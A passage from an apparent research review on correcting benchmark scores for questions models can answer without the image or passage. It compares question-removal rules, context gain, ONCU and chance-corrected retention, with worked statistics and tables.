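The example assumes that p₀ is 0.25, p_v is 0.70, p_t is 0.90 and p_vt is 0.95. SRCoD gives the question the label with the highest score, which here is that either input is enough. It also converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, but these are not probabilities that a label is correct. Even if models always succeeded with either input and always failed with neither, the correct label would get a share of only 48%.

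Model answers alone can be misleading. If the models can't read molecular diagrams, for example, a question may seem to need both inputs even though the image alone is enough. SRCoD therefore also estimates how much information the image and text each contain about the answer, and adjusts its results towards that estimate. The adjustment is stronger when the estimate clearly favours one label.

Zhang and colleagues compared the labels with human judgments on 3,000 questions. Five people tried each question with only the image and options, and five others tried it with only the question and options. An input counted as enough if most of the five people given it answered correctly. SRCoD matched the human label 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the best competing method and 41.5% for comparing accuracy across the conditions.

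SRCoD's results therefore still differ from human judgments on nearly four questions in ten, so it is better suited to surveying a benchmark than to deciding whether to remove a particular question. Some of these differences may not be SRCoD errors, because a person may need the image for a question that a model can answer from its wider knowledge.

SRCoD's labels also don't show why an input is enough. People could answer one question about the colour of a sidewalk without the picture, because sidewalks are usually grey. They could also use their knowledge of biochemistry to work out from the text alone which chemical pathway produces oxaloacetate. Both questions get the same label, although only the second tests expert knowledge.

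### Hidden patterns and written reasoning

Asadi and colleagues argue that people can't find all the causes by hand. They accept that weak wrong options and other known flaws help models guess, but they think models also use hidden patterns in how a benchmark was made. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.1 scored lower when told the image was missing, but other differences between the prompts could explain the drop.

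Brown and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for hidden patterns, because training their text-only model on part of a test helped it answer the rest, though much more on some tests than on others. People could also describe some of the patterns it could learn. Hidden patterns are a kind of cue, and researchers can detect their effect before anyone can say what they are.

Balepur and colleagues are more optimistic about hand-made categories. They propose checking models' options-only reasoning against established rules for writing test questions, to separate correct answers that come from flawed questions from those that come from skilled inference. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of their traces, with 93% agreement with the first. However, GPT-5 couldn't predict from a trace whether the model's answer was right, so right and wrong guesses may come with equally convincing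 explanations.

The disagreement may partly come from the prompts. Balepur and colleagues told models that the question was missing and that they could use any strategy, so openly discussing the options fit the instructions. Asadi and colleagues' prompts implied that an image was included, and models often described an imaginary one instead of mentioning a shortcut. Reasoning is probably more informative when researchers tell the model that something is missing. But the model may then answer differently, so its explanation may not apply to the answers it gives under the ordinary prompt.

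Reading a model's reasoning is most useful for finding possible flaws in a question. If the model mentions a shallow cue, researchers can change that cue and see whether the answer changes. A sensible inference is weaker evidence that the question is sound, since the model could have written it to justify an answer it remembered. Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out leaked questions, although none of the questions the models inferred matched the original exactly.

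### When more than one cause is enough

A model may have several ways to reach the same answer. One image question asks whether a bicycle, a car, a horse or a building has a green blanket on its back. The wording suggests the horse, which is also the most prominent of the four in the picture. A model could answer correctly from the wording, from the horse's prominence, or from having seen the question in training.

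This can mislead researchers who remove one possible cause at a time. Suppose a model knows a fact about a real person, and the options also contain a cue to the answer. Without the context, it might give these results:

| | Real name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| With options | Right | Right |
| Without options | Right | Wrong |

The model still answers correctly when the options are removed, which shows that its knowledge is enough. It also consistently answers correctly when the name is replaced with an invented one, which shows that the cue is enough. Looking only for failures could therefore miss the effect of both. The results don't show which one the model used when both were available.

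The causes overlap, so researchers shouldn't add up their frequencies. If a model could answer 40 of 100 questions from knowledge and 30 from cues, the number it could answer from at least one of them might be from 40 to 70.

Sometimes a correct answer requires more than one cause. In Joren and colleagues' experiments, a model could take part of a chain of facts from a passage and fill in a missing fact from memory. *BenchChecker* found that memory alone may also be insufficient in coding, where a model that remembers a fix may still fail because it applies the fix in the wrong place.

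## Removing, subtracting or rescaling: how to correct a score

Once researchers know which questions a model can answer without the context, they can correct its score by removing those questions, subtracting the no-context accuracy, or rescaling the result to allow for chance or for how much the context could have helped. These corrections measure slightly different things, and two of them can give different results for which model gained more from the same passages.

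### How many questions luck removes

A removal rule has to specify how many models must answer a question correctly without the context before the question is removed. *RECON* gave its 1,604 questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash without the case files and allowed them to abstain. It removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the three answered correctly. The B-Clean procedure of Asadi and colleagues instead removes a question if any model in the comparison answers it correctly without the context.

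B-Clean's rule removes many questions because of lucky guesses. On a five-option test, a model that guesses is wrong with probability 0.8, so three models guessing independently are all wrong with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. The rule would therefore remove 48.8% of the questions even if all three models were guessing. Removing a question only when at least two of the three answer correctly would reduce this to 10.4%.

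The table gives the share of questions that each rule would remove if the models only guessed. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, drops a multiple-choice question if two models both answer it correctly. Ovcharov tested one model on eight random orders of the options and dropped a question if the model was right at least five times.

| Removed by luck alone (%) | Four options | Five options | Six options |
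|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three models right | 57.8 | 48.8 | 42.1 |
| At least two of three right | 15.6 | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| Both of two right | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| One model right in five of eight runs | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The rules that discard fewer questions because of lucky guesses have a different drawback. If only GPT-5.1 has memorized a fact, a two-of-three rule keeps the question, and GPT-5.1 still gets credit for answering it from memory.

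Letting models abstain should also reduce the number of questions removed because of lucky guesses, but *RECON*'s models abstained only 15–20% of the time on the questions that remained. They had little reason to abstain, because a wrong answer to a six-option question lost 0.2 points, so a random guess scored 1/6 − (5/6 × 0.2) = 0 on average, the same as abstaining. Lucky guesses probably removed few questions anyway, because only 392 of the 1,604 questions asked for a single option. The rest asked for several options, a number, an ordering or a written answer.

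*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* applied the two-of-three rule to QuALITY, a four-option reading test with long passages. The rule removed 49.7% of the 3,972 questions, compared with 15.6% expected from guessing. All three models answered the same 28.8% of questions correctly, compared with 1.6% expected from guessing. Models could therefore answer most of the removed questions from knowledge or cues.

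### What the remaining questions have in common

After B-Clean removed most of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions with their images, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The selection itself can produce a score this low. If a question's wording suggests a wrong option, a model that relies on the wording fails without the image, so the question stays in the test. If the model still relies on the wording when it has the image, it fails again. B-Clean has removed most of the questions whose wording suggests the right option, so the remaining test penalises models for relying on the wording.

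Random guessing doesn't have this effect, since a model that guessed wrongly the first time still has a one-in-five chance the second time. A score reliably below 20% would suggest that the model keeps preferring the same wrong options. However, there is only weak evidence that misleading wording affected GPT-5.1's score of 15.4%. The model answered 37 of 240 questions correctly, where guessing would give 48 on average, and guessing would produce a score that low about 5% of the time. The two Gemini models scored slightly above 20%.

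The 15.4% also doesn't show that GPT-5.1 couldn't read microscope images. Its scores before and after cleaning imply that it answered about 604 of the 802 removed questions correctly when it had the images. It may have read the images for many of those questions, even though it or another model could answer them without the images.

Questions with a wrong answer key also tend to remain after removal. Suppose 20 of the original 1,042 questions had a wrong key, and every model answered them correctly without the image. The grader would mark those answers wrong, so all 20 questions would stay. They would make up 8% of the cleaned test, up from 2% of the original.

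Ovcharov measured how a filter favours questions that the filtering model gets wrong. On the questions left after filtering with Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected by chance. Ten of the 12 other models chose the same option as Haiku 42–53% of the time, compared with 25% if their choices were unrelated. They therefore probably shared some of its mistakes, which may partly explain a score near chance on the filtered test.

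Filtering can also change how hard a test is. When the questions were visible, 12 of 13 models scored about 10 to 28 points lower on the questions Ovcharov kept than on those removed, while GPT-5.6 scored 96% on both. The removed questions may have been easier, or their options may still have helped the models, so the drop in a score after filtering doesn't measure how much no-context answering had inflated it.

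Rewriting the wrong options instead of removing questions didn't produce a neutral test either, because it lowered options-only accuracy to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. A model could then score slightly above chance by rejecting the option it found most plausible and picking randomly among the other three, which would be right (1 − 0.168) / 3 = 27.7% of the time.

The best way to check a filter is to test a model that was not used in the filtering. Qwen3-8B, which was not used to filter QuALITY, scored 33% on the remaining questions without the passages. Correcting for guessing gives a k of about 0.11, so the filter removed most but not all of the questions this model could answer without the passages. The same check showed that the Ukrainian filter was weak, because GPT-5.6 could still answer about half of the remaining questions from the options.

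### What subtraction hides

Subtraction keeps every question and always gives a result. Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting this difference (the context gain) for image tests, and consider it more meaningful than accuracy alone. Subtraction's main weakness is that a model with a high no-context score has little room to improve.

On RACE, the four-option reading test, subtracting and rescaling rank two models differently. Adding the passages raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 67.4% to 96.3%, a gain of 28.9 points, and Gemma 4 26B's from 48.2% to 91.8%, a gain of 43.6 points. By subtraction, Gemma appears to have benefited much more. Rescaling, which divides each gain by the largest gain possible, puts Gemini ahead, because it achieved 89% of a possible 32.6 points while Gemma achieved 84% of a possible 51.8. The test had only 380 questions, so the difference between 89% and 84% could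 be chance.

Guessing also affects the size of the gain. In terms of k, the score corrected for guessing,

context gain = (k with the context − k without it) × (1 − chance)

On a four-option test, a gain of 30 points means that k rose by 40 points. If models have to write their own answers and can't succeed by guessing, the same gain means that k rose by 30 points. Researchers should therefore not compare raw gains between tests with different numbers of options.

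### Rescaling by what the evidence could add

Comparing a gain with the room left below 100% assumes that a perfect score is possible. A model may fail even with exactly the evidence it needs, because the reasoning is too hard or the grader rejects a correct answer. Xia therefore replaces 100% with the score the model actually gets when it receives only the passages needed to answer. This measure is called oracle-reference normalized context utilization (ONCU), where "oracle" refers to the ideal selection of evidence.

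Let *S*_no be the score without context, *S*_c the score with the context under test, and *S*_oracle the score with only the needed evidence. The evidence makes a gain of *S*_oracle − *S*_no available, and the model achieves a gain of *S*_c − *S*_no. ONCU is the second divided by the first:

ONCU = (*S*_c − *S*_no) / (*S*_oracle − *S*_no)

In Xia's example, two systems both score 0.60 with their context, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. We also suppose that both score 0.80 with only the needed evidence.

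| *S*_no | Gain achieved | Gain available | ONCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Both systems score 0.20 below the reference, but this shortfall is 29% of the available gain for the first system and 67% for the second.

ONCU doesn't need a separate correction for guessing. Replacing each score with k subtracts the same chance level from every score and divides by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change. This is true only if all three runs have the same chance level.

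Xia used the measure to distinguish failure to find the evidence from failure to answer from it. In tests with invented text, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 58% of the available gain when given the evidence within a long context, but 98% when a search tool selected a few passages. With 32,000 tokens of context, the first figure fell to 16%. The model could answer from the evidence but had trouble finding it. On HotpotQA, the full context did better than the retrieved passages, 91% to 64%, probably because the search missed some of the facts that had to be combined.

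ONCU is undefined if *S*_oracle equals *S*_no, because the formula then divides by zero. Xia also treats it as invalid if *S*_oracle is lower than *S*_no, since the evidence has not improved the model's score. This can happen when a model already answers well unaided or when the selected evidence leaves out something useful.

On HotpotQA, Xia divided 200 questions into 38 groups and calculated ONCU for each group. For each of three models, nine or ten groups were invalid, and all of them contained questions that compare two things. Without evidence, the models scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on these groups, measured by word overlap with the answer key. By leaving these groups out, ONCU removes many of the questions that models can answer without context, much as a filter would. Xia therefore also reports ordinary scores on all the questions.

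The result also depends on how researchers average the groups. An unweighted average of Qwen2.5-14B's values for the full context on HotpotQA gives 0.906, but weighting each group by its available gain gives 0.948. A small available gain makes the ratio unstable. If *S*_no is 0.78 and *S*_oracle is 0.80, raising *S*_c from 0.79 to 0.81 changes ONCU from 0.5 to 1.5.

Values can exceed 1 because the full context may contain helpful text that the selected evidence lacks. Values below 0 mean that the context lowered the score. Xia limits ONCU to between 0 and 1 when averaging. This makes the results easier to read but hides both effects, so the uncapped values are also needed.

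### Allowing for chance in what remains

Many image benchmarks don't mark which part of an image contains the evidence, so researchers can't calculate ONCU for them. They can still measure how much of a model's accuracy remains when the image is removed. Asadi and colleagues divided accuracy without the image by accuracy with it, but that ratio also counts lucky guesses.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract chance from both accuracies first:

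corrected retention = (accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with it − chance)

On a multiple-choice test, the chance score is the average of 1/(number of options) across the questions. The formula was applied to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that accepts images. BLINK tests visual perception, MathVerse contains math problems with diagrams, and MMVP has two-option questions about images.

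| Multiple-choice questions | With image (%) | Without (%) | Chance (%) | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Without the images, the model kept nearly the same share of its raw accuracy on BLINK and MathVerse, but much more of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse. On MMVP, it kept three quarters of its raw accuracy but none of its above-chance accuracy, because it did no better than chance without the images. That estimate of zero is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.34.

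Without images, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its raw accuracy on MicroVQA. With the same correction, which counts only accuracy above chance, it kept 57%.

The choice of chance level can decide the result. HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions, so chance could be 50%, but models write their answers as free text, so it could also be zero. The model's retention is 0.79 if chance is zero and −0.26 if it is 50%. Retention is undefined if accuracy with the image isn't above chance, as happened with Gemma-3 on a set of multiple-choice questions where it scored 13.5% and chance was 26.8%. InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% on the same set, barely above chance, so its retention of −2.44 is a poor measure of how much it needed the images.

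### Choosing a correction

Ordinary accuracy is enough to compare which model gives the most correct answers when it has the documents. Corrections are useful for comparing how the models use the documents. Removing questions has the advantage that all models still answer the same ones, but the models used for filtering should be different from those being compared. B-Clean's rule uses the same models for both, so adding another model can remove more questions and change every model's score. Publishing results for the full test as well would show how much the filter changed the scores.

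Context gain and ONCU are better for measuring reading because they show what the context adds. Xia intends ONCU for comparing conditions within one model and task, not for ranking models. ONCU also requires someone to mark the needed evidence. Corrected retention is more useful for auditing a test because it shows how much of a model's above-chance score doesn't require the image. All these measures are easier to interpret alongside the scores used to calculate them.

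None of the corrections measures faithfulness, and removing questions can hide the failures that a faithfulness test should find. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment with false numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered from memory 8.2% of the time. Removing the questions it could answer unaided would have lowered that rate to 2.9% without changing how the model behaved. It is better to keep those questions and report them separately.

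### Why a corrected score can't settle a single answer

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Both know the same 50 answers without the passages, and with the passages both get the same 80 right, including those 50. The first model reads every passage and takes all 80 answers from the text. The second recalls the 50 answers it knows and takes only the other 30 from the text. When given only the evidence they need, both models score 90.

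Removing the 50 known questions leaves both models with 30 correct answers out of 50. Both also have a context gain of 30 points, an ONCU of 30/40, or 0.75, and the same retention. Their paired records match question by question, although the models took 50 of their answers from different sources. No calculation based only on these right and wrong answers could therefore distinguish the models.

If a model always answers a question correctly, with or without the context, removal discards the question, subtraction gives a gain of zero, and ONCU is undefined because the evidence can't improve a perfect score. If the model is wrong without the context and right with it, the gain is positive, but the model may still have guessed, or the passage may have helped it retrieve an answer it had already learned. Xia therefore describes ONCU as a measure of how scores change between conditions, which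 doesn't identify what caused an individual answer.

To find out whether an answer depends on the context, researchers have to change it, as they do with edited passages. Ye and colleagues did this with pairs of charts, using the same question for both charts in a pair. In one pair, the model had to give the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is −1 in the first chart and 6 in the second. A model that ignores the chart and always gives the same answer to the same question can't get both right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got both right in 76.8% of 600 similar pairs whose questions named the point, and in none when the images were removed. Success on a pair shows that the model used the image for that question, but the test requires a second image with a different answer.
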